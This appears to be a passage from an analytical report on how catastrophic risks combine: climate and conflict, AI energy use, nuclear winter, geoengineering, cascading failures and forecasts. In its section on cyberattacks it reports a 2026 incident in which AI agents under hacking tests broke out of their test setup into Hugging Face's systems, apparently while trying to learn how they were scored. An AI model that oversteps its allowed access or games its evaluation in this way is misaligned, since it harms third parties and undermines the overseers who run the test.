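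That fits the experts' ranking fairly well. It also implies that better government and less poverty would reduce the damage even if the climate kept changing. Mach and colleagues' experts gave a 67% chance that investment in addressing the known causes of conflict could have reduced the climate-related risk in past conflicts. They gave a 57% chance that it could do so in a world 4 °C warmer.

The phrase is misleading in two ways, and "risk factor" is more accurate. "Multiplier" suggests a known and fairly large number, but the evidence supports a small and very uncertain one that may sometimes be below one. It also implies that safe countries will stay safe, because multiplying a tiny risk still gives a small one. But if severe warming caused mass migration or ended farming in some regions, conflict could begin even in countries with almost no previous risk.

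None of these figures covers war between states, including nuclear war. Climate change could most plausibly contribute to such a war through a dispute over water between nuclear-armed neighbours. In April 2025, after the attack on tourists in Kashmir, India suspended its part in the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between it and Pakistan. The treaty had survived several wars since 1960. Pakistan waters most of its farmland from those rivers and said it would treat any diversion as an act of war. Although terrorism rather than the weather caused India's decision, melting glaciers and less predictable rain will make the water more valuable to both countries and give each more reason to suspect the other when the flow drops.

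### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a 17% rise that brought them to about 1.7% of the world's electricity use. In 2025 the IEA projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, a little under 3% of the world total and slightly more than Japan uses. Reaching that level from 485 TWh would take growth of about 14% a year, slower than in 2025. These figures cover all data-centre work, including e-mail and video, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

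At the world average of about 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating 485 TWh would emit some 220 million tonnes. That is about 0.6% of emissions from energy and about a quarter of what airlines emit. AI is therefore a small but fast-growing direct cause of climate change today.

The strain on local grids is more serious, because companies build data centres close together. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and about a quarter of Virginia's. In July 2024 a fault on a power line near Washington made the voltage dip several times, and about 60 data centres switched to backup generators almost at once. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, about the output of a large power station, and operators had to cut generation quickly to stabilise it. Nobody lost power, but the event could have started a cascade of failures, because similar protective equipment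 at many sites reacted to the same disturbance in the same way.

Growth this fast also affects which power stations stay open. A new gas turbine or an old coal plant can supply a data centre day and night, while a new long-distance line for wind power may take a decade to build. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to identify regions where coal plants could power AI data centres, and the next month his administration ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open just before its planned closure. American officials often justify such measures as necessary to stay ahead of China in AI. Great-power rivalry therefore contributes to both hurried AI development and higher emissions.

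Some AI companies have turned to nuclear power, which emits very little carbon. In 2024 Google and Amazon agreed to support new kinds of small reactor whose fuel contains just under 20% of the fissile form of uranium, compared with up to 5% in most existing reactors. That year several physicists, including Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, warned in the journal *Science* that a country with enough of this fuel could make a bomb without enriching it further. Few such reactors exist, so the danger is small for now. But if they spread widely as a low-carbon way to power AI, they would make nuclear proliferation harder to prevent.

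### How much AI might save

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three parts of the economy. All the world's data centres, including those that do nothing for the climate, would add 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes. Stern is an economist known for his work on the cost of climate change, and five of his seven co-authors work only for Systemiq, a consultancy.

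| Part of the economy | What the estimate assumes AI would do | Emissions avoided in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Better forecasts and grid management get up to 20% more use out of solar and wind equipment | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier and cheaper substitutes take 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More people share rides, and electric cars become cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |
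| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

To reach these numbers, the researchers rated each product on its price, its appeal and how easy it was to get, with and without AI. They then used the history of similar technologies to convert the ratings into market shares. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. On the steep part of the curve, a modest improvement in price or quality can greatly change the forecast.

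Nearly all the difference between the low and high totals comes from food. The high total requires AI to help make substitutes as cheap as meat and dairy in every category within about ten years. AI is good at designing new proteins, as the enzymes in the previous section showed, but companies would also have to build factories and change what people like to eat. American sales of plant-based meat have fallen in recent years.

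The electricity estimate also looks generous. Forecasts can't increase the amount of sunlight, so most of the gain has to come from using power that grids now waste because it arrives at the wrong time or place. If grids waste 5% of solar and wind output, using all of it would raise the useful supply by about 5%. For a 20% gain, grids would have to be wasting about a sixth of the output. That could happen by 2035, when grids will have much more solar power, but batteries and new transmission lines would then be alternatives to AI for reducing the waste.

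Even so, AI could offset its own emissions by achieving an eighth of the low estimate if data centres emit 0.4 billion tonnes, or half of it if they emit 1.6 billion. In 2025, the IEA separately estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, while data centres would emit 0.3–0.5 billion. It added that nothing guaranteed such wide use.

A larger problem is that Stern and colleagues did not count rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper, or AI's effects on polluting industries. Oil companies already use AI to find and extract oil at lower cost. If AI made the world economy 5% larger by 2035 and emissions from energy rose in proportion, annual emissions would be about 1.9 billion tonnes higher, more than half of the low estimate. Stern and colleagues point out that some rebound effects could be helpful, and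 that AI may cut emissions in parts of the economy they did not study.

The emissions savings are also less certain than the electricity use. A data centre uses electricity as soon as it is switched on, while the savings depend on farmers, drivers, grid operators and governments changing what they do. Even if they did, avoiding four billion tonnes a year for 25 years would prevent only about 0.05 °C of warming. That reduction would be worthwhile, but most of the effort to limit warming would still have to come from other policies.

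AI may do more good sooner by helping people prepare for bad weather. Stern and colleagues give the example of Google's Flood Hub, which forecasts floods in more than 80 countries up to five days ahead, long enough to move people, animals and stored grain. If the experts in Mach and colleagues' study are right that climate leads to conflict partly through sudden economic losses, such warnings could also slightly lower the risk of violence.

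### How a nuclear war could cause famine

Burning cities produce soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 10 to 17 kilometres depending on latitude. Soot that reaches the stratosphere absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. It can stay for years and spread around the world, leaving the ground below darker, colder and drier. Scientists who worked this out in the early 1980s named the result "nuclear winter".

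The most detailed estimate of the famine that might follow a nuclear war dates from 2022. The researchers put different amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, as well as catches of fish.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
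|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. Five million tonnes of soot would cool farmland by up to about 1.5 °C and cut the calories from the main crops by 7% over the first five years, a larger fall than any in global harvests since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland would cool by almost 15 °C and crops would provide about 90% fewer calories in the worst years.

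In the smallest war, famine could kill more than nine times as many people as the bombs, with nearly all the famine deaths in countries that took no part. But the figures in the last column depend heavily on how people behave. They are for a world in which international food trade stops completely, people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and some people get just enough food to survive while the rest get none. If the world shared all its food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now used as feed, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Such sharing is unlikely after a nuclear war, though governments might keep some trade going.

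The study also leaves out new crops, greenhouses and unusual foods such as seaweed, which would reduce deaths, as well as fuel and fertiliser shortages and radiation damage, which would increase them. Its larger South Asian war scenarios look exaggerated for today, because India and Pakistan have an estimated 360 warheads between them, not 500, and outside experts think most have yields in the tens of kilotons or less.

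### The dispute over soot

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the same small war, with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, and found that none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter (Reisner et al., 2018, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the five million that earlier studies had assumed. But the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it.

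When Reisner and colleagues placed five million tonnes of soot directly in the upper part of the lower atmosphere, at 9 to 13 kilometres, their model showed about as much cooling as earlier ones had. The two sides therefore disagree much less about how the climate responds to soot than about how the fires would behave. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air in from all sides, sends up a powerful column of hot smoke, while a fire that spreads outwards with the wind does not. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki, with its hills and scattered buildings, did not.

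Critics of the Los Alamos study objected that it simulated a fire in an American suburb, which contains much less fuel than the centre of a large South Asian city. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, tested how much this matters by varying the amount of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot quickly disappeared and the world's average climate did not change. With 160 kilograms, and a hundred simultaneous fires like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

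Real fires provide only limited evidence. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, which shows that sunlight can lift it. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest nuclear scenario. Reisner and colleagues cite large forest fires as evidence for their position because the fires caused no significant global cooling.

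Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned it. If even a successful nuclear attack would starve the attacker's own population, which some researchers call "self-assured destruction", the ability to strike first is harder to justify. Ross sides with the universities but says that neither group has been politically neutral. Incentives are a reason to check results carefully, but they aren't evidence of how high soot rises. The Livermore study deserves extra weight because scientists at a weapons laboratory found that serious cooling was possible.

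The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, traces the effects of nuclear war from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and harvests to society. It finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The uncertainty is especially large for human behaviour and for fires, because nobody has good data on how much burnable material modern cities contain. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much cooling any particular war would cause.

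The National Academies proposed four standard scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, so that different teams could simulate the same war and compare results. Climate scientists have long used standard scenarios this way to study global warming. The National Academies also thought a country would more likely use about half of its arsenal than the whole arsenal some earlier studies had assumed. A United Nations panel is preparing its own report for 2027.

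Governments can take the risk of famine into account before this question is settled. If the smallest war had only a one in five chance of causing the predicted famine, and otherwise caused none, the expected number of famine deaths would still be about 51 million, nearly twice the 27 million from the bombs. Leaving famine out of the estimated harm of a nuclear war would make sense only if the sceptics were almost certainly right. How much the risk of famine deters leaders depends on whether they know about it and believe it.

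Nuclear winter would offset global warming only temporarily. The soot would fall out of the atmosphere within about ten years, but the carbon dioxide would remain, so temperatures would rise again while survivors were trying to rebuild.

### Cooling the Earth on purpose

Solar geoengineering would use a similar effect deliberately. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes show that this works. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for a year or two. A programme might cost a few billion dollars a year at first, which many governments could afford alone. No government runs one, but private companies have begun to raise money for the technology, and Britain has funded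 research that includes small outdoor experiments.

The droplets fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them while greenhouse gases went on accumulating. If a programme were offsetting 1 °C of warming and the flights stopped suddenly, most of that warming would return within one or two decades, on top of continuing warming of about a quarter of a degree per decade. Temperatures would rise several times faster than they do now, and farmers and wildlife would have much less time to adapt.

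Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described in 2013 how this could turn one disaster into a "double catastrophe". A war or pandemic severe enough to ground the aircraft would be followed by rapid warming, just when the survivors were least able to cope with it. After a pandemic, warming would start within a year or two, but a nuclear war that put soot in the stratosphere would first make the world even colder, and temperatures would then rise quickly as both the soot and the droplets disappeared. People might have to change their crops for the cold and then again for the heat within about fifteen years.

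Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a sudden end to geoengineering is less likely than many people assume. Because the droplets fall slowly, governments would have some months to restart flights before much warming occurred. The equipment would be fairly cheap, so several countries could keep spare aircraft, and each would have a strong reason to take over if another stopped. If they are right, only a disaster that disabled all of these countries at once would cause the rebound. A large nuclear war might do that, but most pandemics and regional wars probably would not.

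Political conflict could be more common than collapse. If the monsoon failed after one country had started geoengineering, its neighbours would suspect a connection, and scientists might need years to confirm it or rule it out. China, India and Pakistan all depend on Asian monsoon rains, and all have nuclear weapons. AI could help scientists estimate faster what the weather would have been without geoengineering, but a government that distrusted its rival would also doubt estimates from the rival's model.

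The harm from suddenly stopping a programme depends largely on how much warming it was holding back. Stopping one that held back 0.2 °C would add less than a decade's worth of warming at today's rate. If governments had used the programme as a substitute for cutting emissions and it held back 2 °C, a sudden stop could be a catastrophe by itself.

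## How the separate risks combine

If a nuclear war grounded the aircraft of a geoengineering programme, one disaster would lead to another. Large risks can be much worse together than apart, but how much worse depends on what connects them. Simple arithmetic with invented probabilities helps to distinguish the possible connections.

### Three ways to get two disasters

Suppose the world faces a 1% risk of one catastrophe each year and a 0.5% risk of each of two others, and the three are independent. The chance of a year without any is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995, or about 98%, which leaves about a 2% chance of at least one. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one rises to about 63%.

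The fifty-year figure is right only if the annual risk is known. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, the average is still 2%, but the fifty-year risk is only about 48%. If the lower number is correct, the world has a 90% chance of getting through all fifty years.

Now take just two of the catastrophes, with annual risks of 1% and 0.5%. The table compares three ways they might be related.

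| Relationship | Both in the same year | At least one in a year | Overall risk of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005% | 1.495% | 0.5% |
| Common cause, with each individual risk unchanged | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| The first raises the risk of the second to 10% | 0.1% | 1.495% | 0.595% |

In the second row, a common cause makes the disasters tend to happen in the same years. A double disaster becomes twenty times as likely, but the chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, because the same number of disasters is now spread over fewer years. In the third row, causal amplification makes a double disaster as likely as in the second row, but it also raises the overall chance of the second disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is the same as in the first row, because every extra disaster comes in a year that already had one.

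A risk factor that is not itself a catastrophe also affects how often years with a catastrophe occur, whereas links between catastrophes mainly affect how severe those years are. For example, if AI made nuclear forces harder to hide and so doubled the second risk to 1% in every year, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 1.5% to 2%.

Double disasters matter most when together they do more harm than the sum of the two. Suppose either catastrophe alone would kill 100 million people, but both together would kill a billion, because the first had destroyed the hospitals and food stores needed to survive the second. The expected toll is about 1.54 million deaths a year if the risks are independent and 2.3 million with the common cause, even though neither disaster has become more likely.

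### Why the terms of the risk formula move together

The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, so a 20% rise in each raises risk by 73%. There are at least three reasons to doubt this calculation, including that it treats the terms as independent, which they are not if attackers seek out weak targets.

The weakest systems may also be the most damaging to lose, in which case multiplying average vulnerability by average cost understates the expected loss. Suppose half of a country's computer networks have a 10% chance of failing under attack and would cost $1 million each if they failed, while the other half have a 50% chance and would cost $9 million each. Multiplying the averages (30% and $5 million) gives an expected loss of $1.5 million per attack. Calculating the expected loss for each half and then averaging gives $2.3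 million.

Threat, vulnerability and consequence also affect each other over time. A hospital that pays a ransom to hackers funds their next attack, so the consequence of one attack increases the threat of another. If AI raised all three terms by 20%, and the new weaknesses then attracted 20% more attackers, risk, which is the product of the three, would rise by 107% instead of 73%.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes linear from non-linear paths to harm. Chin classes the misuse of AI to make a biological or nuclear weapon as linear, because one actor follows a series of steps towards a release, and safeguards can block particular steps. On a non-linear path, small failures interact, as in the accidents that Perrow's theory describes. Chin also separates first-order effects, such as mass unemployment caused by automation,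 from second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow.

The distinction is useful, although few real dangers are purely linear. A biological attack may begin with one group in one laboratory, but the death toll would depend on hospitals, borders and public trust.

### Cyberattacks and shared software

Cyberattacks can connect otherwise separate risks because power grids, hospitals, laboratories and armed forces often run the same software. The NotPetya malware of 2017 first spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It soon reached the American drug maker Merck and the Danish company Maersk, which handled almost a fifth of the world's container shipping. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

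The malware would have done much more damage to Maersk if a power cut had not already taken its office in Ghana offline. The company lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network, but one copy survived in that office, and staff used it to rebuild the network within about ten days.

Shared software is dangerous even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Suppose ten power companies each have a 1% annual chance of a serious software failure. If they all use different software and fail independently, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails and almost no chance that all ten do. If they all depend on one program and it is the only source of failure, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. Sharing the program makes a year with any failure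 less likely, but when it does fail, no neighbouring company can help because they have all failed too.

AI could have the same effect if thousands of organisations came to rely on a few models. It may also make attacks easier to start and harder to trace. But the companies that make those models could fix a flaw once for all users.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other organisations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The testing organisation METR later reported that hundreds of agents had taken part, although the test was designed to keep them apart. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

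The intrusion shows how a failure can cross organisational boundaries without anyone intending an attack. OpenAI controlled the test, while Hugging Face owned the systems that the agents entered, and at first neither company could see the whole event. The incident did not cause a catastrophe, and it is weak evidence of how often such failures will happen.

Testing AI models individually can miss the risks of using them together. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, argues that several models could be dangerous together even if each is below a company's danger threshold. For example, an attacker could give different parts of a task to different models. Kasirzadeh was criticising the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, since replaced, which defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an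 AI model". That definition would have excluded a war that began after AI-assisted cyberattacks had disabled power supplies in several countries.

### False information, overload and rivalry

Governments in a crisis have to act on reports they cannot fully check. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a false news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, longer than an intercontinental missile would need to arrive.

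Neither mistake required AI. Generative AI makes convincing false video and audio much easier to produce, and it also lets officials dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. But such fakes do not always work. In March 2022, a fabricated video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Ukraine had warned people to expect such a fake, Zelensky quickly denied it, and it had no visible military effect. False information has reached senior officials, but there is no publicly known case of an AI-generated fake changing a decision about nuclear weapons.

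One risk can also worsen another by overloading institutions, a connection that is less dramatic but has better evidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health services postponed other work, and in 2021 about 25 million children missed some or all of their basic vaccinations, six million more than in 2019. This left more children vulnerable to other diseases. However, masks and lockdowns also almost eliminated seasonal influenza for a year.

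Overload can make a moderate rise in several risks much more serious. For example, an emergency agency might be able to handle two crises at a time but be responsible for five independent kinds, each with a 10% chance of occurring in a given year. It would face three or more crises in 0.9% of years. If each risk doubled to 20%, this would rise to 5.8% of years, more than six times as often. Extra staff and supplies may therefore be more valuable than they look in an ordinary year, when nobody uses them.

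Great-power rivalry is the clearest common cause. The Federation of American Scientists argues that geopolitical and commercial competition weakens the incentive to slow AI deployment or pay for shared safety measures. Rivalry could make disasters coincide more often. Suppose one year in ten is tense, and the two annual risks are 5.5% and 2.75% in tense years and 0.5% and 0.25% in calm years. The averages are still 1% and 0.5%, but both disasters strike in the same year about three times as often as they would if they were independent.

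Rivalry can also stop governments from talking when they most need to. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. But rivals sometimes cooperate against a shared danger. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the Soviets donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

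### From a failed harvest to a nuclear crisis

The following sequence is hypothetical. It uses India and Pakistan because some of the steps have already happened there separately. Someone could write a similar story about other countries.

| Step | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| 1. The monsoon fails and harvests fall | Strong. India had severe droughts in 2002 and 2009, and grain output fell sharply in 2002. |
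| 2. Exporting countries ban food sales, and prices jump | Strong. Russia banned wheat exports after a heatwave in 2010, and India restricted rice exports in 2007–08 and 2023. Prices rose each time. |
| 3. Food prices cause unrest and weaken Pakistan's government | Mixed. Many countries had food riots in 2007–08, but experts rank poverty and weak government above climate as causes of conflict. |
| 4. Pakistan blames India for low rivers, militants attack India, and India retaliates | Partial. A militant attack, Indian strikes and a water dispute all happened in 2025, but hunger did not cause them. |
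| 5. A cyberattack or false report convinces one side that the other is preparing a nuclear strike | Weak. Both sides spread false information in May 2025, but none is known to have caused a nuclear alert. |
| 6. One side uses a nuclear weapon | None. No country has done so since 1945. |

The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this scenario. They are still possible, but the fact that food crises are well documented does not make the final step more certain. AI could affect several of the steps, for example by forecasting the drought early enough for governments to buy grain, or by helping someone produce the false report.

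If each of the five steps after the failed harvest had a 20% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 0.03% chance, or about one in 3,000. But many other sequences could lead to the same outcome. If there were a hundred, all equally unlikely and independent of each other, the chance of at least one happening would be about 3%. A reader can therefore find each sequence far-fetched and still take the overall danger seriously.

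People tend to wrongly judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion was only one of the ways relations could end. A vivid account of one disaster setting off another may likewise seem more probable than it is.

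The sequence is more useful for finding places to interrupt it. Halving the chance of any one step would halve the chance of the whole sequence. Grain reserves can make the second and third steps less likely, and they would be worth having even if no food crisis led to a war. Direct contact between armies can do the same for the fourth and fifth steps. Indian and Pakistani military commanders used an existing hotline to arrange the ceasefire in May 2025.

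### Sudden catastrophe or slow erosion

People who worry about catastrophe from AI have usually imagined a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper is about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so its claim is stronger than saying that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

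Under the decisive hypothesis, one very capable system reaches everything from factories to power grids, and nothing stops it as it grows more powerful. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary systems each damage a few parts of society, and damage to one part weakens the others.

To show how separate risks can combine, Kasirzadeh imagines a "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Cyberattacks then disable power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments cannot work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

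Whether small shocks accumulate depends on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year's disruptions do 10 points of damage and that collapse begins at 45 points. A society that repairs half of its total damage every year will never have more than 20 points. One that repairs only a fifth will pass 45 in the eleventh year, even though the disruptions do the same damage every year. Supporting the accumulative hypothesis therefore requires evidence that AI is weakening society's ability to repair damage as well as causing new problems.

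Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and was larger than before the pandemic by the end of 2021, partly because the same connections carried vaccines, money and scientific data.

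The scenario also relies on a bigger trigger than the theory suggests. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the scenario's trigger is simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario makes a severe global crisis plausible, but its weakest point is the claim that nobody could ever recover from it.

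The two hypotheses overlap somewhat. Kasirzadeh uses the philosopher Toby Ord as an example of the decisive view because Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. But in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord also describes risk factors that make such an event more likely. He measures a factor's contribution as the difference between the risk the world faces now and the risk it would face with that factor at its lowest possible level.

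Ord guesses that great-power war adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, compared with the roughly one in 1,000 he attributes directly to each of nuclear war and climate change. The slow erosion that Kasirzadeh describes could count as a risk factor in Ord's sense, though Kasirzadeh goes further and claims it could be the main cause of an existential catastrophe.

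Contributions measured in Ord's way cannot simply be added. If a 5% risk requires both great-power rivalry and a serious AI failure, removing either would remove the whole risk. Each therefore contributes five percentage points, and adding them gives 10%, twice the actual risk. So there may be no single answer to how much of the danger is due to AI.

### Polycrisis

Other researchers start from crises in general rather than from AI. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and it became popular after 2022, when war, inflation and the effects of the pandemic coincided. In a 2024 paper, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues defined a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and significantly harm humanity's prospects. They distinguish slow stresses, such as warming or growing inequality,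 from the fast events that trigger a crisis. They say crises can become entangled through shared stresses, domino effects and feedback between systems.

The concept of a "polycrisis" is more useful than a list of current crises because it includes the connections between them, but it is still mainly a vocabulary for describing those connections. Researchers can usually find some connection between two crises that have already happened, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against the idea. The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the term in 2023 as a name for history happening.

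The claim that "everything is connected" cannot be tested, because it is consistent both with shocks spreading and with shocks fading. A testable version has to specify a particular link, how large its effect should be and how soon the effect should appear. For example, if AI is weakening a country's ability to cope, the country should take longer to recover from similar power cuts or cyberattacks in 2030 than it did in 2020. Ecologists have found that some natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. It is much less clear whether societies do the same.

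A fair test must also include shocks that did not spread. The 2008 financial crisis caused severe unemployment but no war between great powers. World food prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but fell below their pre-war level within a year as farmers planted more and shippers found other routes. Studies that start from famous cascades will overestimate how common cascades are, because few histories are written about shocks that stopped.

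### A model of five catastrophes

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 paper by Trond Undheim of Stanford University and a co-author, is one of the few attempts to quantify whole cascades. It tracks 19 indicators, including economic output and trade, to 2075. Its five scenarios are a technological boom and collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms and a world war. The model then combines them.

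The modelled economy recovers from almost any single catastrophe within about 25 years, but when several strike close together around 2050, it does not recover by 2075. The paper finds that as few as three to five catastrophes can put humanity on a path towards extinction if the interaction between them is modest. If they merely double the damage, severe effects appear only after five to seven. The paper's conclusion puts the number at "two or more".

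These numbers, including the lack of recovery, follow largely from what the researchers assumed. For the combined scenarios, they made growth negative and allowed only a minimal rebound before 2075. In the scenario where everything goes wrong, they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3.

Whether growth returns matters far more than the multiplier, as a simple example shows. An economy that shrinks by 5% a year for twenty years ends at 36% of its original size. Multiplying the annual decline by 1.3, to 6.5%, leaves it at 26%. But if the economy shrinks by 5% a year for only five years and then grows by 3% a year for the next fifteen, it ends at 121%.

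*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* acknowledges that it could not model all the interactions, and it measures effects only on economic growth. It does not model deaths, so it uses "extinction" to mean a steep economic decline that might eventually lead to actual extinction. Its boom scenario also assumes that fusion power would produce a net gain of energy by 2025 and a thousand times more energy by 2050. The paper is best read as a detailed set of "what if" questions. It shows that combined disasters would be terrible if they prevented recovery, but it does not show how likely that is.

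### What assessors and forecasters say

The American government has approached the subject more cautiously. A 2022 law required a national assessment of global catastrophic risk, and the think tank RAND published a comparison of six threats in 2024. RAND judged the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI to be rising, and those from asteroids and supervolcanoes to be stable. It also said AI could make other threats worse. RAND compared the threats instead of adding them up, which avoids false precision but leaves their combined risk unestimated.

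Forecasting tournaments produce estimates of total risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median estimate was a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, was 9%. Months of discussion and financial rewards for persuasive arguments did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

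The experts' median estimates of 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war already add up to the 20% total, leaving nothing for pandemics. These figures need not contradict each other, because different specialists answered different questions and medians do not have to add up. Some respondents may also have expected the risks to overlap. If an AI error started a nuclear war, both an AI specialist and a nuclear specialist might include it, so adding their figures would count the same war twice.

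Disagreement about AI is larger still. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, and was more willing to trust arguments with many logical steps. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. These are disagreements about how to reason, so new data may not settle them quickly.

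### Whether such probabilities mislead

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Depending on the three hidden sides, the probability of rolling a star could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. A reasonable estimate based on the visible sides, one in three, doesn't show that range.

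In the mathematical theory Lohn uses, the first figure (1/6) is the *belief* in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it. The second (4/6) is its *plausibility*, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. An assessor can record the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I) as three numbers that add up to one. The ordinary probability is then C / (C + N).

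People can agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and still disagree about its probability, because they disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn constructs an example in which the sceptics and the concerned group both assign a belief of 0.0005 to catastrophe. If the sceptics put the evidence against it at 0.4995, their probability is 0.1%. If the concerned group put it at only 0.0015 and regard the rest as unknown, their probability is 25%. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them.

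For cascades, plausibility can be thousands of times greater than belief. If each of the five links from a failed harvest to nuclear use had a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.6, and the evidence for each link were independent, the whole chain would have a belief of one in 100,000 and a plausibility of about 8%. A reader given only a single number between the two would learn very little about how much is unknown.

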